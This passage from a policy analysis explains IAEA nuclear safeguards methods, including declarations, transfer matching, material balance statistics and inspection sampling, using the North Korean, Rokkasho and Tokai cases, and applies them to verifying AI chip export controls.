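That gives about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, samples taken in 1992 should all have shown about 10 per cent. The IAEA's results instead indicated that it had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented. Plutonium left in the waste should contain the same mix of isotopes as the plutonium extracted from that fuel, but the plutonium in the waste and glove boxes had a different share of plutonium-240. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from a US government laboratory, former staff recall that Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the two to gloves that don't fit. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed,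 which implied that it had contained more plutonium.

None of this established how much plutonium was missing from the report. The extra material amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it came from the research reactor, but could have been several kilograms if it came from the 5-megawatt reactor. Albright thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but warned that estimates of the country's stock could be too high because nobody wanted to underestimate it.

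North Korea denied hiding anything. It said waste from a small 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly accounted for variations in the fuel's irradiation. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought a few of the discrepancies might have innocent explanations, though the glove-box measurements did not. North Korea could have strengthened its case with detailed operating records, but it provided few.

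More waste could have settled the question, and US satellite photographs suggested two places where it might be. Early pictures of a site near the research reactor showed the pattern of round and square holes typical of Soviet-designed waste stores, but later pictures showed the site covered by soil and landscaping. The other place was a building beside the radiochemical laboratory. Early pictures showed that it had two storeys, with trenches running towards the laboratory, but earth had since been banked around the lower storey. Inspectors visited the building in September 1992, before they received this information, and saw only one storey.

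North Korea refused to let the inspectors return. It argued that both sites were military, that the United States had fabricated the intelligence, and that opening one base would lead to demands to open another. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that Blix formally requested a special inspection, one outside the routine programme, on 9 February 1993. The Board of Governors backed the request later that month. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

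The IAEA could still test one part of North Korea's account, the claim that nearly all of the 5-megawatt reactor's original fuel had stayed inside since 1986. The agency hoped to confirm this by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions in the reactor. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without the measures the agency had requested. It offered samples from the storage pond, but inspectors could no longer tell which part of the reactor those rods had come from. By 2 June the unloading had gone too far for inspectors to select the rods they needed. At the end of 1995, according to Fischer, the IAEA still could not verify that North Korea's initial report was complete.

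### The argument for declaring first

Without declarations, a verifier would have to search for forbidden material, and it cannot search everywhere. The IAEA has far fewer core inspectors than declared locations to cover, and a state might also hide material in other buildings. The standard agreement also caps routine inspection in each state per year, and each reactor raises that cap by only 50 inspector-days. Satellites reduce the problem for large facilities such as reactors and big data centres, which are difficult to hide from above. They are much less useful for finding a few kilograms of plutonium in a cellar or a rack of servers in an ordinary office block.

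A detailed declaration gives inspectors particular statements to test. The samples were able to contradict North Korea's account because it gave a date, a number of campaigns and a source of fuel. If North Korea had declared only "some plutonium research", evidence of work in three different years would have been consistent with the declaration. A holder with something to hide will prefer to be vague, so the verifier needs to decide how much detail to require. Even a detailed declaration gives inspectors nothing to test about a place that the state leaves out.

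The argument also depends on a false declaration being difficult to sustain, because it has to agree with every other report and measurement. North Korea could write anything in a logbook, but the entries had to match the product, the waste and the americium in the glove boxes. The difficulty depends on having evidence that the holder cannot alter. Ten documents from the same office provide little more assurance than one, since one person can make them all agree.

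Nuclear inspectors have many independent physical checks, because irradiation leaves isotopes behind and plutonium decays at a fixed rate. An AI chip carries no comparable physical record of where it has been, so a chip verifier would have to get more of its cross-checks from other companies and from measurements made at the time.

If the verifier proves a statement false, the falsehood is itself evidence. Fischer notes that North Korea could legally have separated plutonium under the NPT if it had fully declared the material and placed it under safeguards. Because its account was wrong, North Korea had to explain an activity that it could have reported lawfully.

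This is the weakest of the premises, since people make mistakes and a verifier cannot tell from a wrong figure alone why it is wrong. Treating every correction as an admission of cheating would also discourage honest holders from correcting their errors. The IAEA instead tells states to submit an initial report even if they are unsure it is complete, since they can amend it later. A single error therefore matters less than a contradiction that remains unexplained after repeated requests.

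Critics can fairly object that a state may use its declaration to steer inspectors towards what it wants them to see. Under the standard agreement, inspectors on routine visits have access only to agreed "strategic points", which the agency selects using design information from the state. Iraq hid much of its weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. In North Korea, inspectors entered a building without learning that it had a lower floor.

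A state can steer inspectors away from hidden work most easily when it keeps that work physically separate from its declared work. North Korea used the same glove boxes for both. It also let inspectors take wipe samples before it was obliged to allow them, and the former IAEA staff interviewed by PNNL believe it did not know how much the samples would reveal. A government that knew would allow less voluntary sampling.

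The objection shows that a verifier needs information from outside the declaration and some right to look beyond it, but not that the verifier would do better without a declaration. When North Korea complained about the use of foreign intelligence, the IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's initial report, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. Without a report to compare with its samples, the IAEA would have had a much weaker reason to ask for access.

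### Matching the shipper's report with the receiver's

The IAEA's most routine cross-check compares reports from the two parties to a transfer. If a plant in Canada reports shipping a batch of uranium to Japan, a plant in Japan should report receiving it. If no plant reports receiving it, the material may have disappeared on the way. When a plant reports receiving material that no one reported shipping, the material's origin is unexplained.

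In 2016 the IAEA was receiving reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, about 500,000 of them domestic or foreign transfers, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Software automatically paired about 95 per cent of the domestic transfers but only 25 per cent of the foreign ones. Even if it had paired 95 per cent of all transfers, staff would have had to sort out 25,000 a year, and the true number must have been higher.

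The receiver must first report the quantity that the shipper declared, even if its own scale gives a different figure, and file a correction afterwards. This lets the software match both reports to the same batch before anyone compares the weights. The material balance report then lists the difference between the two weights on a separate line, as the shipper/receiver difference.

Most unmatched transfers have mundane causes. For example, two plants may use different codes for the same material, or a report may give the code of a facility that has closed. In one exercise that Gilligan and colleagues set for officials, a ship broke down and returned to port after its cargo had already been recorded as an export. The IAEA sends states lists of unmatched transfers, but according to the study, some stay unresolved for years or even decades. After that long, it is hard to tell whether a gap is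 suspicious or just a clerical error.

Matching also requires a separate report from each party to a transfer. Nuclear-weapon states report many of their transfers voluntarily, so sometimes only one side files. Even when both parts of a report are filled in, they may come from the same party. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires an American company that receives certain nuclear material from abroad to fill in both the supplier's and the receiver's portions of the transaction report. The record is complete, but comparing its two halves tests only whether the company copied its own figures correctly.

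### Two-sided reports for chip transfers

If the cloud company in Johor sold its eight-chip server to a firm in Penang, also in Malaysia, each company would file its own report under a shared transfer number. No regulator has published a form for this, but it would probably need fields like those in the nuclear reports.

| Subject | Seller's report | Buyer's report | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
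| Chips | Identity of each chip sent | Identity of each chip received | Someone removed or swapped a chip |
| Companies | Seller and buyer | Buyer, seller and the buyer's parent company | An undisclosed intermediary took part |
| Place | Site of departure and delivery address | Site where the chips are now | The shipment went somewhere else |
| Date | Dispatch | Arrival | A long gap may hide a detour |
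| Terms | Sale, lease, repair or scrapping, with any licence number | The same, plus the intended use | The parties describe different deals |

The forms should list chips individually, because a repair shop or reseller can split up a server. Chips are in one respect easier to match than uranium, because two honest companies should agree exactly on which chips changed hands, while two honest plants may get slightly different weights for the same cylinder. The buyer should read each chip's identity from the hardware on arrival, because copying it from the invoice would only repeat the seller's claim.

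The nuclear deadline for reporting inventory changes would be too slow for AI chips. A sale on 1 January need not be reported until 2 March, and a smuggler could fly a server to another continent in a day. The two-week advance notice for uranium exports is a better model, with the buyer's confirmation due within days of delivery.

If only the seller had to report, BIS would learn that a company in Johor claims to have sent eight chips to Penang, but not whether the Penang firm exists, ordered the server, received all eight chips or has already passed them on. The buyer would also have made no statement that an investigator could later prove false. If only the buyer had to report, a smuggler could buy a server and stay silent, and no seller's report would reveal the omission.

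The additional protocol offers a compromise. Exporting states report shipments of specialised nuclear equipment every quarter, and the importing state must confirm a shipment within 60 days, but only if the IAEA asks. BIS could require every seller to report its sales and then ask randomly selected buyers to confirm them. This would save a lot of paperwork, although 60 days would give a dishonest buyer plenty of time to prepare an answer.

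Even two matching reports would provide less assurance for chips than for uranium. A uranium export normally passes through the accounting authorities of two governments, while both chip reports might come straight from private companies that want the deal to go through. A smuggler who owned both the seller and the buyer could make the reports match. To detect this, the verifier would need evidence that neither company can produce itself. A fast signed reply from each chip after delivery would show that it was outside China at that moment, but would not confirm that it was in Penang. For older chips that cannot sign a reply, someone would have to visit the site and read the serial numbers.

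## Material balances and measurement error

Matching two reports of a transfer shows whether the shipper and the receiver agree, but not whether the receiver still has the material six months later. A later loss should show up at the operator's yearly stocktake, in the material unaccounted for (MUF). For each material balance area,

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The opening stock is the amount the operator found at the previous physical inventory, and shipments include waste and anything else that left the area. Suppose a plutonium workshop starts the year with 100.0 kg, receives 50.0 kg and ships 45.0 kg. The books predict 105.0 kg, but the operator finds 103.2 kg:

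100.0 + 50.0 − 45.0 − 103.2 = 1.8 kg.

A positive MUF means some material appears to be missing, and a negative one means the operator found more than the books showed. Honest operators get both, because all four figures are measurements and each is slightly wrong. Powder also sticks to equipment and liquid stays behind in pipes, which the IAEA calls hold-up. Some plutonium leaves in waste that is hard to measure. Theft would raise the MUF too, and inspectors cannot tell the cause from the number alone.

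Whether 1.8 kg matters depends on the likely size of the measurement errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the MUF is the square root of the sum of the four squared errors. If each measurement has a standard error of 1 per cent, the errors are 1.0, 0.5, 0.45 and 1.03 kg, which combine to about 1.6 kg. A workshop that had lost no plutonium would then show an apparent loss of 1.8 kg or more about one year in eight, so a loss of that size would be weak evidence that any was missing. If each measurement has an error of only 0.3 per cent, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 kg. Chance would then produce a loss that large less than once in 10,000 years, so it would justify a search for the missing plutonium.

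Adding up the MUF over several years also helps distinguish theft from some accounting errors, because each year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock. If the operator overlooks a 1.8 kg can in December and finds it the following December, the first year's MUF will be 1.8 kg too high and the second year's will be 1.8 kg too low, so the errors cancel. If the plutonium was stolen, the loss remains in the cumulative MUF. But a biased instrument can produce a similar pattern. If the gauge that measures receipts always reads slightly high and a different, accurate one measures shipments, the plant will appear to lose material every year.

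### Items and bulk material

Most reactors and fuel stores do not need these statistics. They are item facilities, where nuclear material stays in identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies, that nobody opens or alters on site. An inspector can count the assemblies, check their serial numbers and use a detector to confirm that they match their labels. The MUF should be exactly zero. If the records list 200 assemblies and the inspector finds 199, measurement error cannot explain the difference.

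Bulk facilities, such as plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess used fuel, handle powder, liquid or gas. The IAEA expects their material unaccounted for (MUF) to differ from zero. It also treats fuel pellets as bulk material when the operator does not identify them individually. The pellets could in principle be counted, but an item must have its own identity in the accounts.

The precision of bulk material measurements depends on the method. A radiation detector held against a container can estimate its contents to within 1 to 10 per cent, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, while chemical analysis of a sample achieves 0.1 to 1 per cent. The IAEA also publishes the uncertainty it expects for a whole material balance, based on operating experience from the 1970s. This is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 per cent for making uranium fuel and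 1 per cent for reprocessing plutonium. It is 4 per cent for scrap stores and 25 per cent for waste stores, which contain mixtures that are hard to measure.

### How much material is significant

A percentage measurement error has to be converted into an amount of material and compared with the amount that would be dangerous to lose. For the dangerous amount, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

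| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The figure for less enriched uranium is higher because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further. A cylinder holding 1,500 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent contains 60 kg of uranium-235, a little less than one significant quantity. Some critics think the values are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* discusses a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, to cut them about eightfold, which would lower the value for plutonium to 1 kg.

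### The limit at large plants

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan was designed to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. A measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent would give its annual MUF a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Suppose they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when nothing is missing. In a normal distribution, 5 per cent of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so inspectors would raise the alarm when the MUF exceeds 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. If somebody removed 132 kg, measurement error would push the MUF below this threshold half the time. To trigger the alarm with 95 per cent probability, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, for a total of about 3.3 standard deviations,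 or 264 kg. This is 33 significant quantities.

Removing one significant quantity (8 kg) would barely change the chance of an alarm. The alarm would sound in about 6 per cent of years with an 8 kg loss, compared with 5 per cent of years with no loss. Inspectors could lower the threshold until they caught 95 per cent of 8 kg losses, but the alarm would then also sound in about 94 per cent of years with no loss.

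The problem grows with the size of the plant. The table's plutonium figure for Karlsruhe, a German pilot plant that closed in 1990, comes from *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009). The figure for Tokai, an older Japanese plant, assumes 100 tonnes of fuel a year with the average plutonium content of the fuel it had processed by 2003. All three rows assume an uncertainty of 1 per cent.

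| Plant | Plutonium a year | Standard deviation of MUF | Loss detectable with 95 per cent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg |
| Tokai | 700 kg | 7 kg | 23 kg |
| Rokkasho | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |

At Karlsruhe, an annual balance could therefore come close to meeting the IAEA's goal. Detecting 8 kg at Rokkasho would require reducing the uncertainty of the whole balance to 0.03 per cent, which is lower than chemists usually achieve on a single sample.

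### Miller's critique and the IAEA's replies

Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument in a 1990 paper on whether IAEA safeguards were effective at bulk-handling facilities. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) revisit his argument in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* and conclude that most of the problems persist. They give the detectable loss at an 800-tonne plant as 246 kg, which corresponds to slightly less plutonium in the fuel.

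The IAEA's outside advisers recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with false alarms below 5 per cent. Because the agency could not achieve this at large plants, it adopted a looser "accountancy verification goal" based on what instruments could measure. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency fitted the standard to its safeguards instead of making the safeguards meet the standard. The agency dropped the looser goal from its criteria in 1991, but its measurements did not improve as a result.

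Miller suggested measuring more accurately inside the plant and in its waste, and closing the balance far more often. The IAEA has put most of its hopes in more frequent balances, known as near-real-time accountancy. A plant that processes 8,000 kg in 50 working weeks handles 160 kg a week. One per cent of that is 1.6 kg, so the loss detectable in a single week would be about 5 kg, which is below 8 kg.

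That calculation leaves out the plutonium already in the tanks and pipes, which somebody would have to measure at the start and end of every week. Stopping a large plant to clean it out and take a full inventory takes about a week, so the operator must measure or estimate the contents while the plant is running, which adds error. Researchers at Karlsruhe estimated in 1985 that the method could detect a sudden loss of about 17 kg at a large plant and a gradual one of about 24 kg. This is much better than 264 kg, but still two or three significant quantities.

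A thief who took 160 grams a week would have 8 kg after 50 weeks. No single weekly balance would reveal the theft, so analysts look for a trend across many balances. How well this works depends on the kind of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel, so 50 independent weekly errors of 1.6 kg combine to only about 11 kg. If the whole 1.6 kg comes from a biased instrument, the error repeats every week and reaches 80 kg by the end of the year, the same as with a single annual balance.

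Such biases are a practical worry. At Rokkasho, dissolved fuel is first measured accurately in a tank where instruments determine the liquid's volume from the pressure of air bubbled through thin tubes. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the builders put sheaths around the tubes to steady them, but trials before the plant handled any used fuel showed that air collected under the sheaths and distorted the readings. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money.

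Near-real-time accountancy also performed poorly at the THORP reprocessing plant in Britain. In 2001, the plant's operator and inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, described the system there as fully operational. A pipe later began leaking dissolved fuel inside the plant, and about 190 kg of plutonium, almost 24 significant quantities, escaped from the pipe before anyone found the leak in 2005. The accounts gave the first warning, before the plant's safety detectors, but only after eight months, Kuperman and colleagues report.

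The IAEA also replies that a balance does not have to detect a diversion on its own, because plutonium can only leave a plant by a physical route. Early in the process, a litre of dissolved fuel contains about 2 grams of plutonium, so diverting 8 kg would mean removing some 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive liquid. Near the end, 30 to 40 litres of concentrated solution would be enough. Inspectors can therefore focus on the places where removal would be easiest, and use seals, cameras and sensors to watch for it.

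An international forum of governments and inspectorates reviewed the problem between 1988 and 1992. *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum* reports that a wide range of techniques was available for safeguarding large plants effectively. The IAEA then used many of them at Rokkasho. It installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, shared an on-site laboratory with the Japanese authorities, and planned to verify the plutonium in process about every ten days. Johnson, who ran the IAEA's Rokkasho project, writes with Ehinger that everyone had always recognised that measurements alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity there. The extra measures are meant to show that the plant is operating as declared.

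Kuperman and colleagues doubt that this closes the gap. A reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover them all, and they worry that a shared laboratory could let the operator tamper with samples. They also cite an instrument system at Rokkasho with an uncertainty of 6 per cent. The IAEA's own specialists accept Miller's arithmetic, so the disagreement is about how much the other evidence is worth. That is hard to settle because nobody can calculate a detection probability for a network of cameras and sensors as they can for a material balance. The network makes diversion considerably harder, but it does not justify a claim of 95 per cent confidence.

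Material can also be missing when the MUF is small. Rokkasho was running tests in 2007, and figures from CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that follows nuclear power, show that the part of the plant where plutonium is separated and stored began the year with 737 kg. It separated 1,880 kg more and ended the year with 2,612 kg. Most of the small difference was radioactive decay and waste, and the MUF was just 1.3 kg. With a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, the standard deviation would have been about 19 kg, so the same MUF could easily have occurred if 8 kg had gone missing.

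### The shortfalls at Tokai

Two Japanese plants at Tokai had discrepancies much larger than a significant quantity, but the IAEA never accused the country of diverting material from either.

One factory made mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium. Soon after it opened in 1988, operators noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the glove boxes. They worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on a way to measure the powder without taking the boxes apart, but the overall uncertainty was about 15 per cent. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was powder in the boxes, the measurement could be off by more than 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb had been removed.

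The agency wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, recover the powder and analyse it chemically. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, made the discrepancy public in May 1994. Officials then confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a company spokesman said (Nuclear Monitor, *PU no longer unaccounted for?*, 1994). The operator shut the factory, spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Recovering most of the missing plutonium was good evidence that it had not been diverted, but the remainder was still at least one significant quantity.

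The other discrepancy was at the reprocessing plant, which had opened in 1977. In January 2003 the Japanese government said the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). That was almost 3 per cent of the total. Strictly speaking, this was a cumulative shipper/receiver difference, not a MUF, because it compared the plutonium that reactor operators calculated was in their used fuel with the amount the plant recovered.

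The government revised the figure about two months later and explained the 206 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Mixed with high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

Japan's government blamed the remaining 59 kg on the difficulty of calculating how much plutonium a reactor makes, and said the IAEA had endorsed its findings. Kuperman and colleagues question how the government could be so precise about plutonium in waste and old fuel tubes, which are among the hardest things to measure. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA agreed that Japan had not measured past transfers to waste adequately, but said it remained confident that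 nobody had diverted any material.

By the reactor operators' estimates, the plant had processed about 7.1 tonnes of plutonium, so 59 kg is 0.8 per cent of the total and not surprising for this kind of measurement. It is also more than seven significant quantities. Some later work supports the government's explanation. Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of Tokai's records found a characteristic bias for each type of reactor that had supplied fuel. Errors in reactor calculations would produce this pattern, whereas a thief would have little reason to take different shares from different reactors' fuel. Still, the pattern does not prove that every kilogram is accounted for.

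### A balance for chips

Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 10,000 AI chips, receives 2,000, sells 500 and scraps 120. The books predict

10,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 120 = 11,380 chips.

The verifier sends a challenge to each of the 11,380 chips, and 11,310 return a valid signature. The other 70, about 0.6 per cent, need explaining. If chips were a powder that the company could measure only to within 1 per cent, the standard deviation would be about 114 chips, and a gap of 70 would attract little attention. A loss would have to reach about 375 chips before the verifier had a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

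Chips, however, are much more like fuel assemblies than powder. Each has its own serial number and, if it supports attestation, its own secret key. Chips are counted in whole units, so the balance should come to zero, as at an item facility. The verifier can compare the list of chips in the books with the list of chips that responded. This comparison identifies the 70 by serial number, so an investigator can look up when each last responded, where it was meant to be and who last handled it.

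Comparing lists also reveals problems that comparing totals would miss. Suppose ten of the 11,310 replies came from genuine chips that do not appear in the company's books. Then only 11,300 of the expected chips replied, and 80 are missing rather than the 70 that the totals suggest. The ten extra chips also need an explanation, because the company may have bought them without reporting the purchase.

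In this example, the company says 40 of the 70 are spares it has switched off and 25 are awaiting repair. It has no explanation for the other 5.

| Company's explanation | Chips | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Spares, switched off | 40 | Ask the company to switch on the ones the verifier picks |
| Awaiting repair | 25 | Compare the serial numbers with a list from the repair firm |
| None | 5 | Trace each chip from its last reply and last transfer report |

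The tests matter because the company's explanations are themselves declarations. A smuggler would describe missing chips as spares, and a verifier who accepted that without checking would reduce the gap from 70 to 5 while learning nothing about the other 65. Five chips are far too few to train a leading AI model. But 1,000 companies that each lost five would lose 5,000 in total, so the verifier should add up unexplained gaps across companies and years.

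Chip balances will have gaps even when a company is honest, though for different reasons from plutonium balances. Clerks mistype serial numbers, enter sales twice or record a delivery in the wrong month. A repair firm may return a replacement board with a different chip on it. Unless somebody records the swap, the company's list will show the right number of chips but include one that is gone and omit the one that replaced it. Chips also stop replying to checks when they fail or lose their connection, and older models that cannot sign a reply would never answer.

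An engineer could not calculate a standard deviation for these errors from an instrument's specifications. A verifier could learn from experience how many mistakes honest companies make, but a dishonest company could keep its thefts within the usual number. The advantage of chips over plutonium is that the verifier can eliminate the uncertainty. Once someone finds a mistyped serial number, that discrepancy is permanently resolved, whereas even a careful measurement of a tank of plutonium solution has a margin of error.

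Scrapping is the weakest part of the chip balance. The company subtracts the 120 scrapped chips from its expected inventory, so if it had secretly sold them, the balance would still close and the verifier would not expect them to respond. Tokai had a similar problem with waste, because about half of the 206 kg had gone into liquid that nobody had measured properly. A chip verifier would need evidence of destruction from someone other than the owner, such as a recycling firm that records each chip's serial number before shredding it.

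Chips are also closer to bulk material early in production. A factory prints many of them at once on a silicon wafer, and the share that works varies from wafer to wafer. A dishonest manufacturer could report good chips as defective and sell them, and an outsider who knew only the usual failure rate would face the same statistical problem as an inspector at a reprocessing plant. Giving each chip an identifier on the wafer, before testing, would let the verifier ask for each rejected chip individually.

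## How much to check and how soon

A fuel factory may hold hundreds of containers and a cloud company thousands of chips, so a verifier usually examines a sample. The sample size depends on the smallest loss that would matter and how sure the verifier wants to be of detecting it. How often inspectors return depends on how quickly someone could use the missing material.

The standard safeguards agreement commits the IAEA to timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, but does not define "timely" or "significant quantities". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the agency's advisory group worked on the definitions for several years and decided that four things needed numerical values: the quantity, the time allowed, the risk of detection and the chance of a false alarm.

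### From conversion time to timeliness goals

The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within a maximum time, called the timeliness goal. It bases this goal on conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The conversion times below come from the IAEA's glossary, and the timeliness goals come from training slides by Zahradnik (2011), in *The IAEA and its Safeguards System*.

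| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, fresh mixed-oxide fuel or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, practised with substitute metals, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. Few states could meet those conditions, so most would take longer. The estimates also exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

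Even so, the detection goal for plutonium metal is longer than the metal's conversion time. A state that removed the metal the day after an inspection could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back. Weekly visits would close that gap but would require about four times as many inspectors.

The timeliness goals deal with abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once. To detect slow theft in small amounts, the IAEA relies mainly on the yearly material balance. A store of plutonium oxide therefore gets a full stocktake once a year, and inspectors make shorter visits in between to check that no large amount is missing.

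The agency relaxes some of the goals if it has found no sign of hidden nuclear activity in a country. According to Zahradnik, the interval then rises from three months to twelve for used fuel, and from one month to three for fresh mixed-oxide fuel at ordinary power reactors. Used fuel is of little value to a bomb-maker without a reprocessing plant, so a country with no secret plant would need much longer to exploit it.

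A smuggled AI chip works as soon as someone installs it, with no conversion needed. But the harm is gradual, because training a large model takes weeks or months and a chip stays useful for years. Discovering a diversion after a month could therefore still help BIS block the next shipment, though it would probably be too late to recover the first one.

The Chip Security Act leaves the time limit to the Commerce Department. The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, calls for a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The rule must allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. If Commerce allowed 30 days, honest owners could fix a broken connection without filing a report, but a smuggler would also have 30 days to move a chip before a report was due.

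### The sampling formula

Suppose a store holds *N* containers and a thief has emptied *d* of them. An inspector who picks *n* at random has a probability of *n*/*N* of picking any particular container, and so a probability of 1 − *n*/*N* of missing it. The probability of missing all the empty ones is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If β is the highest probability of missing the theft that the inspector will accept, the number of containers to check is

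*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)),

rounded up to a whole number. To find *d*, the inspector divides the amount that matters by the average amount in a container, again rounding up.

In a store with 200 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a thief would have to empty four to get 8 kg, one significant quantity, so *d* is 4. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is 0.562, and 200 × (1 − 0.562) is about 87.5, so the inspector must check 88 containers.

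The formula gives a slightly larger sample than needed because it doesn't account for an inspector never picking the same container twice. An exact calculation for this store gives 87. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* found that the exact answer is at most three items below the formula's in any case relevant to safeguards.

Checking 88 of 200 containers is a lot of work, and the IAEA does not always aim for a 90 per cent probability of detection. Its glossary lists three common levels.

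| Level | Chance of detection | Containers to check out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 per cent | 11 |
| Medium | 50 per cent | 32 |
| High | 90 per cent | 88 |

If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of detecting the theft on each visit, and the thief cannot put the plutonium back, the overall chance of detection grows with each visit. Over twelve monthly visits with a fresh random sample each time, the chance of missing the theft every time is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. The inspectors would very probably discover it within the year, but most likely not within the month that the timeliness goal allows.

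The IAEA used to set its inspection effort by type of facility, assuming that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. It now plans for each state separately. Analysts identify plausible ways the state could acquire weapons material and set a detection target for each, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given time. A chip verifier could similarly check new resellers more heavily than companies with a long record of accurate declarations.

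### Gross, partial and bias defects

A thief who knows that inspectors look for empty containers can take a little material from each of many containers instead. Safeguards specialists distinguish three kinds of defect in a declared item. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect, a substantial part remains. In a bias defect, the loss is so small that only an accurate measurement will reveal it. The table shows three ways of taking 8 kg from the same store, and how many containers inspectors must sample in each case for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one affected container.

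| Taken from each container | Defect | Containers affected | Containers to check | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | Gross | 4 | 88 | A quick radiation reading |
| 1 kg | Partial | 8 | 51 | A longer reading that estimates the amount |
| 80 g | Bias | 100 | 5 | Precise weighing and chemical analysis |

Taking a little material from each of many containers makes each loss harder to detect, but it also makes an inspector more likely to pick an affected container. The precise test needed to find such small losses is the slowest and most expensive, but it therefore needs the smallest sample. Inspectors do not know which method a thief has used, so they give many items the quick test and a few the precise one. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, sets out a way to calculate the sample size for each test.

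The sample sizes in the table assume that the detector always identifies a defective container. If it identifies a half-empty one only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of catching the 1 kg thefts with 51 checks falls from 90 per cent to about 84 per cent. To get back to 90 per cent, the inspector needs either a better detector or a larger sample.

Nobody can remove 4 per cent of a chip, so chips have no obvious equivalent of a bias defect, but servers can have partial defects. If a smuggler removes two chips from an eight-chip server, an inspector who only counts server cases will miss the removal. To detect it, the inspector has to open the server or have each chip return an identifier.

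### Why predictable visits fail

The sampling formula also assumes that the store's contents are the same during the inspection as on any other day. A state that knows the date can borrow material from another plant to replace what is missing, or put dummy fuel assemblies where the real ones should be. The IAEA lists both among its standard examples of concealment. Chip owners can similarly pass an audit with non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British think tank.

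Inspectors can counter this by choosing dates at random and giving little or no warning. The state learns of an unannounced inspection only when the inspectors arrive, while a short-notice random inspection comes with a brief warning, often so that an official can meet them at the plant. At some fuel factories, the operator also sends regular declarations of what is on site to an electronic mailbox and cannot change them later. When inspectors arrive, they compare what they find with a declaration the operator made before knowing they were coming.

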